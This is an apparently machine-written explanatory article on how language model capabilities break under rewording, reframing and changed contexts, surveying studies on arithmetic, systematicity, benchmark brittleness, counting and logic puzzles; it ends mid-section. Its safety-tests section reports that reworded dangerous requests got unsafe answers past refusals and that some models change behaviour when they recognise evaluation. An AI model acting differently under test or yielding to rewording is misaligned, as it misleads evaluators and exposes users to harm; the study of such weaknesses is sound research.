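# Compositional failures of language models: when capabilities break under rewording, reframing and changed contexts

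## Capability, invariance and composition

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. People test what such a model can do by setting it tasks and counting the correct answers. A high score on a set of sums, for example, does not always mean that the model can add. Models that score highly on a task can fail when someone rewords it, replaces it with an equivalent question, joins it to a second task or surrounds it with other text. Researchers have documented such failures in areas including arithmetic, moral judgement and the refusal of dangerous requests.

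A language model may correctly complete "44 + 22 =" with 66 and then give a wrong number for "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared these two formats in thirteen models, whose median accuracy was 87.4% on sums in digits and 36.4% on the same sums in English words. A child who could read both lines but got only the first right would puzzle a teacher. Saying that a child can add implies that she will get sums right beyond those she has already done, in any notation she can read.

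When we credit a model with a capability, we predict from its performance on some tasks that it can do the whole class. De Varda and colleagues point out that many different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The prediction can therefore be wrong even when every observed answer is right, for example if the model's mechanism works only for digits.

Many inputs in the class differ only in surface features, which are properties that do not affect the correct answer, such as spelling, layout, names or word choice. Changing only these features produces a meaning-preserving variant, which has the same correct answer and needs the same reasoning. Invariance requires that the model's answer not depend on such changes. If M(x) is the model's answer to input x, and T is a change that affects only surface features, the model is invariant under T when M(T(x)) = M(x) for every x in the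 class.

That formula doesn't require the answers to be right. A model that gives 65 for both versions of the sum is invariant and wrong. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) calls agreement with the truth "external validity" and agreement between answers that ought to be equal "internal consistency". It illustrates the difference with the rule that a number divisible by 2 and by 3 is divisible by 6. If a model denies that 12 is divisible by 2 and 3, and also denies that it is divisible by 6, it is consistent but mistaken. A model that accepts the first claim and denies the second is inconsistent, and a tester could detect this without knowing which numbers divide 12.

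Other members of the class are built from simpler tasks. Composition means using the output of one operation as the input of another, written g(f(x)). In "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?", f maps a landmark to its country and g maps a country to its capital. Researchers call this a two-hop question. This example is a flawed test because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a model could answer correctly by associating the tower with the city, without identifying the country. The Leaning Tower of Pisa is a better choice because the same shortcut would give Pisa instead of the correct answer, Rome.

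A compositional failure occurs when a model fails on a whole task but succeeds on its parts, or on the same parts in another arrangement. The sum in words can be an example. If a model can turn "forty-four" into 44 and can add 44 and 22, but gets the worded sum wrong, then it has failed to combine the two abilities.

### Systematicity

The idea that related abilities should come together is older than language models. Its classic statement is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They called linguistic abilities systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others. They contrasted this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where someone could learn how to say that John loves the girl without learning how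 to say that the girl loves John. No native speaker knows how to say one but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn exempted vocabulary, which people learn piecemeal, so a person can know the word "cat" without knowing the phrase "deciduous conifer".

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this observation by arguing that sentences have parts. If English permits the pattern noun phrase, transitive verb, noun phrase, then anyone who knows that pattern and the expressions "John", "loves" and "the girl" can understand four sentences, including "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John". If each sentence were an unanalysed whole, understanding one would give no reason to expect understanding of the other, just as knowing the word "rabbit" gives no reason to expect someone to know "tree". They argued that the same holds for thoughts, so thoughts must have parts too, and concluded that the mind is not a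 connectionist network, the term then used for what are now called neural networks. They allowed, however, that a network might implement a symbolic system.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, soon objected that the argument assumes networks lack structured representations, although connectionists had repeatedly built networks that have them. The reply that now has most support is that networks may acquire compositional abilities through training, with no symbols built in. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that language models produce new sentence structures and combine concepts unlikely to have appeared together in their training data, and that humans, measured by the same standard, are not perfectly systematic either. They also grant that a gap remains, and that a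 misspelling or a change of capitalisation can alter what a model does.

Two studies of this question point in different directions. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained an ordinary transformer (explained below) on a long stream of small invented languages, in which some words stand for symbols and others for operations such as "repeat three times". On one test, 25 people gave the rule-governed answer 80.7% of the time, and the best network gave it every time. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the strictly rule-trained version of that network on 100 new questions in the same kind of language, trying each question with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 questions correctly under every assignment and 25 correctly under none.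 It often failed one question that differed by a single colour word from a question it could answer. Its training included only words for repeating something two to eight times, and it could learn a new word for eight repetitions but not for nine.

That network is tiny and has a vocabulary of a few nonsense words, so its errors are little guide to how often a large language model fails. But they show that a model can get a perfect score on a test of a handful of questions and still fail completely on a quarter of the closely related ones.

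Goodale and Mascarenhas have a further complaint, which better scores would not answer. Imagine a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of all four would behave systematically, yet the list gives no reason why the four belong together, and it was that reason Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. The question concerns what is inside the system, and here there is newer evidence on the networks' side, from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Networks store information as vectors, that is, lists of numbers. If a network encoded a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out identical. One remedy is to pair each word, or filler f, with a vector for its position, or role r, and to add up the pairs:

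W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b rescale and shift the result. McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal vectors of several small networks and seven large language models. When they replaced the network's own vectors with the formula's, its behaviour stayed largely the same. They could also edit a single role. For example, when they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were clever instead of the doctor.

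These networks encode roles and fillers although nobody designed them to, so the strong claim that ordinary networks cannot acquire such structure looks hard to defend. But a model that has this structure may not use it for every wording of every task. Unlike a symbolic system, which is systematic by default, a language model has to be tested for systematicity, and the results may differ from one ability to the next.

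### Four kinds of change

Testing for invariance means altering a task and checking whether the model still succeeds. The mildest changes affect only surface features, such as writing a sum in words or renaming the people in a word problem. Reframing goes further and asks about the same fact in a different logical form. For example, "Is 12 divisible by 6?" can be replaced with the equivalent question "Is 12 divisible by both 2 and 3?" It can also be negated, which changes the correct answer from yes to no.

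A tester can also combine simpler tasks into one. An example from Maasch and colleagues gives the cost of travelling from X to Y as 1.5 and from Y to Z as 2.0, and asks for the cost from X to Z. A model that can read off both figures and can add may still fail to answer 3.5. Finally, a tester can change the context while keeping the task's wording the same, for example by putting "44 + 22 =" after ten pages of a lease. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies in which equivalent framings, the order of the information and irrelevant text all changed models' answers.

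The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Getting from 2 and 3 to 6 requires an inference, so a model that fails the reframed question may have failed at that extra step. Changing only surface features adds no such step, at least in principle.

### The parts of a transformer

The structure of transformers, the models discussed here, helps explain why a change that means nothing to a reader can matter to a model. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and assigns each token a vector. The digits "44" and the word "forty-four" therefore start out as different vectors. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model), and each layer adds something to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream.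 They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it.

Each layer has two components, which write to the stream one after the other. If h is the stream at one position and l the number of the layer, then

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

The attention part has several heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current position and every earlier one, gathers information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads move information between tokens, so for the worded sum they have to carry both numbers to the final position, where the answer begins. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, works on one position at a time and contains thousands of neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based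 Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as a detector that adds its own fixed vector to the stream when a certain pattern is present there, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into next-token probabilities, which sum to one. The program uses these to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

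Because the stream is a sum, the final score for "66" splits into a contribution from each head and each MLP block, if one ignores a rescaling step. One can then look for the few components responsible for an answer, which researchers call a circuit. This search needs care because what a late component writes depends on what earlier ones wrote. Nothing in the design forces "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" to produce the same internal state. The model has to learn this in training, and it may do so for only some phrasings.

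A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so it continues whatever text it receives. All thirteen models in the arithmetic comparison were base models, and each was given a single worked example and had to answer immediately. Each model therefore had to do all the computation between the question and the first token of its answer in one pass through its layers.

A chain of thought loosens the limit because the model writes out intermediate steps as text, and each token it writes becomes input for the next. When asked for the capital of the country where the Leaning Tower stands, the model can write that the tower is in Italy and then only has to find the capital of Italy. A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained further to write a long chain of thought before answering. Results from base models may not carry over to reasoning models. When Maasch and colleagues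 gave models increasingly complex causal problems, errors grew for every model except o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

### Safety tests

Developers and regulators rely on invariance whenever they use a test to forecast behaviour. In a typical safety test, the tester sends the model a list of dangerous requests, each in one standard wording, and counts how often it complies. The public will word their requests differently. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 370 such requests, using the standard wording and four other versions with the same intent. Depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests drew a safe response in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. Repeating the standard wording five times produced no such reversals in the two models they checked,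 so chance variation between runs does not explain the result.

Average rates barely changed from one version to the next, and no version was the most dangerous for every model. A tester who compared only averages would have noticed little wrong. Models were also inconsistent on harmless requests, refusing in one wording what they had answered in another. The five models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the newest, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the weakness in the method does not depend on the model's age.

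Wording can also distort the grading, since the grader is often a language model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve versions of the grader's instructions, and the measured rate of harmful responses from one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of that variation was between instructions that differed only in phrasing.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Changes in context make the gap harder to close. Some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Varying the wording of every test question does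 not remove the difference between evaluation and real use.

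## Changes of wording, format and subject matter

Much of the research on surface features goes back to a finding about prompt layout in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The study used 53 tasks in which a model picks its answer from a fixed set, with one or five solved examples in each prompt. It changed only details such as the capital letters in labels, the spacing between fields, and whether the options had letters or Roman numerals. With ten random layouts per task, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst layouts had a median of 7.5 percentage points, and it reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model from Meta. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from the same period, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56. Larger models and extra examples did not remove the effect. Which model scored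 higher could also depend on the layout. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout 14% of the time.

### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

Some of these swings came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve versions of the instructions. For multiple-choice questions, they first scored the open models with a common method that takes the option the model rates most probable as its answer, even if the model would have written something else. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard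 deviation fell to about half a point. Sclar and colleagues also ranked options by probability in their main results, so the scoring probably accounts for part of their largest swings.

Individual answers can change between versions even when average accuracy stays steady. Hua and colleagues had people check the written answers to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve versions. The model was right under some versions and wrong under others on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Scoring therefore largely explains the large swings in average accuracy, but not the changes in individual answers.

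Rewording a prompt can also break the format of a model's answer without changing the answer itself. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and to reply in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. They used one base prompt and three paraphrases, and ran each three times. Llama-3-8B produced readable JSON 95% of the time with the base prompt and 15% of the time with one of the paraphrases. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 99% to 31%. Yet both models mostly chose the same categories as before. Other models, such as Mistral-7B, kept to the format under every paraphrase. An unreadable reply is as bad as a wrong one for software that depends on the JSON, but it is poor evidence that the model cannot classify the news items.

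### Brittlebench

In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues tested many more kinds of change on newer models. The October 2026 version covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including GPQA, ARC and MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. The table shows how many percentage points five of the models lost under the most damaging change in each group, compared with the original questions.

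| Group | What changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | typos, missing function words, split or merged words, stray spaces | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 7.49 | 9.42 |
| Padding | quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 | 5.41 | 6.65 | 21.61 |
| Added material | a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | 1.56 | 4.75 | 0.83 | 1.88 | 14.78 |
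| Paraphrase | new wording of the question by GPT-4o | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score, and the strongest models fared little better than the rest. Each figure is for the worst change in its group, so it overstates the typical loss. Stray spaces caused Claude Opus 4.5's 6.49-point loss, whereas merging words lowered its score by 1.92 points and extra spaces around punctuation by 0.19. The losses also varied considerably between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the loss from word-level changes was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

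Paraphrasing did little harm to most models, and Llama 3.1 8B scored two to three points higher on the paraphrased questions. GPT-5 was the exception, although the interval for its drop is wide (0.7 to 12.4 points). Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may really be robust to rewording, or that a language model's paraphrases may be easier to process because they tidy up the language.

The word-level changes were severe, but almost all the questions remained answerable. In the typo condition, each word had a 50% chance of containing errors, and the stray-space condition put up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten. GPT-5, this time with medium reasoning, judged 2,400 altered questions and found five that had lost something essential, such as one in which the words "greater than" were broken up. Three experts who annotated a smaller sample agreed with its judgments 94% of the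 time. Brittlebench has no human scores for the altered text, and people would probably score somewhat lower on it too.

Unreadable answers may account for part of the losses here as well. The models had to put their chosen letter inside a tag, and a program extracted it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included solved examples and had quotation marks around it. Most of these questions have four or five options, so guessing would have scored around 20% or more. The model must therefore often have failed to give an answer the program could read. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes cut the score of Qwen3-32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken spelling into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs could not run even where their logic was sound.

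A single change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Many of these alterations may be small, since any swap between neighbours counts and some of the models are close together (Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B differ by less than two points on the original questions). Rank correlations give a better idea of the size. They were about 0.9 for extra spaces around punctuation, close to an unchanged order, but only 0.63 for line breaks around the prompt.

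Romanou and colleagues found that writing out a chain of thought made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly more robust to typos, missing function words and stray spaces, though the benefit was statistically detectable. These changes lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without a chain of thought (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with one (from 93.02% to 90.64%). They also slightly lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as rated by GPT-5, so they seem to affect the same steps that might have repaired the garbled question by restating it.

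These accuracies are far higher than Claude's 78.64% on the original questions in the main results. The chain-of-thought comparison excluded questions where the program could not extract an answer, and it pooled all questions instead of weighting the six benchmarks equally. In the main results, the same three changes lowered Claude's accuracy by 5.1 points on average. The smaller drop after these exclusions is consistent with the suspicion that unreadable answers inflated the losses, though the different weighting could also have contributed.

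A newer model, GPT-5.4, handled misspelled text worse with reasoning than without it. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared its standard and thinking modes, which had nearly equal accuracy on clean text. Under simulated keyboard errors, the thinking mode lost 14.7 points on average, the largest loss of any frontier configuration in the study. The study used small samples of 100 questions, and its noise differed from Brittlebench's, but neither result supports the idea that more reasoning makes a model robust to bad spelling.

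### Separating wording from difficulty

Gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in an average, as they did in the safety tests of Zhou and colleagues. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measured brittleness, the share of the variation in a model's correctness that comes from how questions are presented rather than from differences between the questions themselves.

Suppose a model answers several items, each in several variants. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if it answers item i correctly in variant j, and 0 if it does not. Let pᵢ be the share of variants in which it gets item i right, and p the share of correct answers overall. Each result's distance from the overall average has two parts:

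Yᵢⱼ − p = (pᵢ − p) + (Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

To get the variance, square both sides and average over all items and variants. The squared right-hand side contains the product 2(pᵢ − p)(Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ), which averages to zero, because within each item the deviations from that item's own mean add up to nothing. A row of ones and zeros with mean pᵢ has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). So

Var(Y) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

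The first term is the item part, which is large when the model finds some items consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is the prompt part, which is large when the model gets the same item right in some variants and wrong in others. Brittleness is the prompt part divided by the total. Here is an example with two items in four variants each:

| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | pᵢ | (pᵢ − p)² | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
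|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |

Half the answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Items account for 0.0625 of this and prompts for 0.1875, so the brittleness is 0.1875 / 0.25, or 75%.

If the rows were 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 0, accuracy would still be 50%, but brittleness would be zero. If they were 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, accuracy would be 50% on every variant, but brittleness would be 100%.

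On this measure, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. For each model, Romanou and colleagues added up the variance due to wording on all the benchmarks and divided it by the total variance. Across models, brittleness exceeded 50% on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty was the larger source of variance on the other four benchmarks.

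A brittleness of 50% means that half of the variance comes from the prompt, not that half of the answers change with it. If a model gets 98 of 100 items right in every variant and the other two right in half of their variants, its total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 and the prompt part is 0.005. Its brittleness is then just over 50%, although its answers change on only two items. Brittleness can therefore be high because a model makes few consistent mistakes.

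The prompt part is also an upper bound on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. Language models often choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose that a model has a 75% chance of getting item 1 right however the item is worded. Four single runs could easily produce the row 1, 1, 1, 0, and the calculation would attribute the lone failure to variant 4. Separating the two influences requires several runs of every variant, which splits the variance three ways:

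Var(Y) = item part + wording part + run-to-run part

If each variant is run several times, the variation due to wording can be estimated from the differences between the variants' averages, and the run-to-run variation from the differences between runs of the same prompt. With only one run per variant, the two cannot be separated. Romanou and colleagues set Claude's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This should have kept the run-to-run variation small, but they could not rule out such variation for commercial models in general.

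A harsher set of changes would raise every percentage score, so the scores can be used to compare models tested on the same set but are not fixed properties of a model. The measure also records only whether an answer is correct, so it misses cases where new wording changes one wrong answer to another.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Brittlebench suggests that ordinary rewording does little harm to performance, but another large study, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), found much bigger losses. It tested 23 models, including several from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families, on texts rewritten in two ways. In one, a language model replaced words with synonyms. In the other, a parser first worked out which grammatical changes a sentence allowed, and the language model then changed the grammar but kept the words, for example by turning an active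 sentence into a passive one.

On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and grammatical changes lowered it by 1.64. The gap was much narrower on SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. Synonyms lowered the score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by 3.38 points and grammatical changes by 2.72. On AMEGA, a set of open-ended clinical questions scored out of 50, synonyms lowered the score by 1.25 points and grammatical changes by 0.54. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of language.

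The MMLU result should be interpreted with care, because some of the synonyms changed the question. One item concerns the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who argued that some human motives are more basic to survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. In the rewritten item this became "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". The language model was instructed to leave technical terms unchanged but did not do so here. A student who knew the theory well might hesitate over "Ladder of necessities", because answering the new item also requires recognising the theory under a different name. The new item is therefore not strictly a meaning-preserving variant.

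How often this happened is unclear, but two comparisons suggest that it matters. On SQuAD, where the rewriting had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, synonyms did only slightly more harm than changes to grammar. In Brittlebench, GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, and about 98% of human annotators' ratings of the paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points to synonyms in the MMLU test of Kostić and colleagues, but only 0.83 to lexical paraphrase in Brittlebench, averaged over six benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.1 points in the MMLU test and gained 2.7 in Brittlebench. The benchmarks differ, but such a wide gap is probably due more to which words the rewriting replaced.

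On MMLU, larger models' scores fell more when words were replaced with synonyms (the correlation between the logarithm of size and the loss was 0.84), while on SQuAD and AMEGA they tended to fall less. Kostić and colleagues take this as evidence that scale does not reliably bring robustness. On MMLU, however, the smallest models had little accuracy to lose, because rewording a question can't hurt a model that couldn't answer the original. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would give, and lost 0.9 points.

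The ranking of the models on MMLU hardly changed under either kind of rewriting. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.98 for synonym changes and 0.99 for grammar changes. On SQuAD, τ was 0.87 for grammar changes, although the average loss was only 2.72 points, compared with 7.72 for synonym changes on MMLU. A small average loss can change the ranking more than a large one if it is spread less evenly across the models.

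### Counting different kinds of things

The subject matter of a task can also be a surface feature. For example, a list of ten cities has the same number of items as a list of ten chemicals. Many tests that change the subject matter also change other things. The benchmark GSM-Symbolic, for instance, changes both the names and the numbers in school maths problems, and new numbers require a new calculation. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) tried to isolate subject matter with a benchmark called WhatCounts. A model must count the items in a list, which are all distinct and separated by vertical bars. The items are addresses, chemical names, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols such as emoji. The lists range from 7 to 650 items, and there are 80 lists of each kind.

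Ríos-García and colleagues tested four models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the kind of item each model counted best and the kind it counted worst, for the original prompt and for two of the controls described below.

| Model | Original prompt | Separator named | Items in tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
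| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The headline figure of more than 40 points therefore applies only to o3. With 80 lists per kind, chance could easily produce a gap of about ten points between the best and worst of six kinds, even if a model counted them all equally well. So the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are weak evidence, but those for o3 and Claude are too large to dismiss as chance.

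Several features other than meaning differ between cities and chemicals, and Ríos-García and colleagues ran a series of controls to exclude them.

A chemical name takes about 41 tokens on average and a symbol about 3, so a list of chemicals is far longer for the model than a list of equally many symbols. Ríos-García and colleagues built lists with roughly equal numbers of tokens (about 100, 1,000 or 10,000). The gaps remained above 25 points for every model, and they grew for all but o3. This doesn't rule out token count as the cause, because equalising the tokens introduced a new difference. A list of 1,000 tokens holds roughly 25 chemicals or 350 symbols, and counting to 350 is harder. Stronger evidence against token count is that difficulty did not follow the number of tokens per item. Symbols have the fewest, yet they were surprisingly hard to count, while the models coped well with longer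 items such as phone numbers.

**Separators.** A model might not treat the vertical bar as a divider between items, especially if the items contain punctuation. But naming the separator in the question made almost no difference to the results of o3 and Claude, the two models with a clear gap, so this does not explain their gap.

**Tagged items.** To count items, a model must first tell where each one begins and ends. Ríos-García and colleagues tested this step by asking models to copy the list with each item inside a pair of tags. Three of the models did this much better than they counted, which suggests that they could find the items but added them up wrongly. This was not true of o3, the model with the largest gap, so the test doesn't show which step caused its errors. In a second test, the input already contained the tags. DeepSeek's gap nearly disappeared, but the gaps for o3 and Claude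 did not shrink, so unclear boundaries cannot be the main cause in those two models.

**Shuffled tokens.** To test whether the meaning of the items affects the result, Ríos-García and colleagues scrambled the order of the tokens inside each item, so that the name of a city became a jumble of the same fragments. The test excluded Claude because its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is not public. At first accuracy changed substantially, most of all for the strongest model, but the question still asked about "cities", which makes little sense for a list of jumbled fragments. When the question also named the separator, the results for scrambled and intact items were similar. Ríos-García and colleagues infer that the models respond to the typical tokens of each kind of item and not to what the items mean. The kind of item still affects the count, but apparently through its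 tokens, which fits awkwardly with the title of their paper.

OpenAI lets users choose how long o3 reasons. Longer reasoning barely changed its overall accuracy and tended to widen the gap, so too little reasoning does not explain it. Letting o3 run Python code, which can count a list exactly, raised accuracy but widened the gap further.

Training on unrelated data can change which items a model miscounts. Ríos-García and colleagues compared six versions of Tulu-2-13B, an open model, each trained further on 60,000 examples of preferred and rejected answers from one of three general datasets, none of which involved counting. Overall counting accuracy stayed between 20% and 22%, but accuracy on phone numbers rose from 20% to 30% in one version, and accuracy on addresses fell from 16% to between 9% and 12% in all six. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, no version's score changed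 by more than 2.5 points.

The evidence for the individual shifts is weak. Two versions trained on the same data with different algorithms differed by seven points on phone numbers, which Ríos-García and colleagues treat as a small difference. All six versions are also compared with a single baseline measurement, so if that baseline was high by chance for addresses, all six would appear to have got worse. If the result holds on more lists, a developer could not assume that a model's weak spots stay the same when something else is updated.

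### Counting in other and newer models

Models outside the WhatCounts study also count some kinds of items better than others. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on lists of 3 to 15 items. All seven counted random strings of letters and digits better than common English words, by 7 to 24 points, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens. This is better evidence against the token-count explanation than the control in WhatCounts, because the two kinds of list had the same number of items. Random strings are more distinctive than common words, which may make them easier to keep apart.

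The seven models failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-32B was right on every list of ten items but on only 5% of lists of eleven, because it often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. Llama 3.1 70B usually answered too low, and OLMo 2 32B tended to give one of a few mid-range numbers. A tester who learned where one of these models fails would still know little about where the others fail.

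Newer models can mostly count short lists correctly. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on sequences of up to 20 items and found 78% accuracy with 2 billion parameters, 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion. The test did not compare different kinds of items, but a model that never miscounts would be equally accurate on all of them.

Models still depend on surface features when sequences are longer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to count repetitions of a single symbol. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Capacity depended heavily on how the sequence was written. One frontier model could count the letter "a" up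 to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. Repeated measurements of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, far too little to explain this drop. Reasoning did not generally increase capacity. Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

Dai and Fan also compared the effect of notation with that of the choice of model by testing eleven combinations of symbol and separator on 16 models. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and differences between notations for 6%. The rest came from measurement noise and particular pairings of model and notation. The models that counted best in one notation were mostly the best in the others too. Among six open-weight models with similar capacities, the model accounted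 for 39% of the variance and the notation for 30%.

The figure of 6% is consistent with the much higher percentages in Brittlebench because the two studies make different comparisons. Brittlebench compares the effect of wording with differences in difficulty between questions, one model at a time. Dai and Fan compare the effect of notation with differences between 16 models, which ranged from very weak counters to strong ones. The effect of notation is small compared with that range, but it can still determine whether a given model counts to 89 or to 19.

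## Equivalent questions that look different, and different questions that look alike

Reframing, unlike rewording, changes the logical form of a question. "Is Ann older than Ben?" must get the same answer as its converse, "Is Ben younger than Ann?", and the opposite answer from its negation, "Is Ann no older than Ben?" Anyone who knows one answer can work out the other two without learning anything new about Ann or Ben.

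Logic therefore fixes how a model's answers must relate, whatever the facts are. Let P(yes | A) be the share of runs in which a model answers yes when asked whether A is true. Then

P(yes | A) = P(yes | B), if A and B are equivalent

P(yes | A) + P(yes | not-A) = 1

Like invariance, these conditions don't require right answers. Even a model that tossed a coin for every question would satisfy both.

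As in Brittlebench, asking each question only once makes the result depend partly on chance. Suppose a model answers yes to A in 90% of runs and yes to not-A in 10%. It meets the second condition exactly, but single answers to the two questions will contradict each other 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Two answers to A would disagree just as often, so a tester can estimate the noise by repeating the original question.

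### Rewriting the rules of a puzzle

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, made this comparison with logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules and asks whether a statement follows. A fact might be that Carlos is good at soccer, and a rule that anyone good at soccer joins the soccer club. Liu and colleagues kept the facts and the question and rewrote the rules with three textbook equivalences:

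| Equivalence | Original form | Rewritten form |
|---|---|---|
| Material implication | if A, then B | not A, or B |
| Double negation | A | not not-A |
| De Morgan's law | not (A and B) | not A, or not B |

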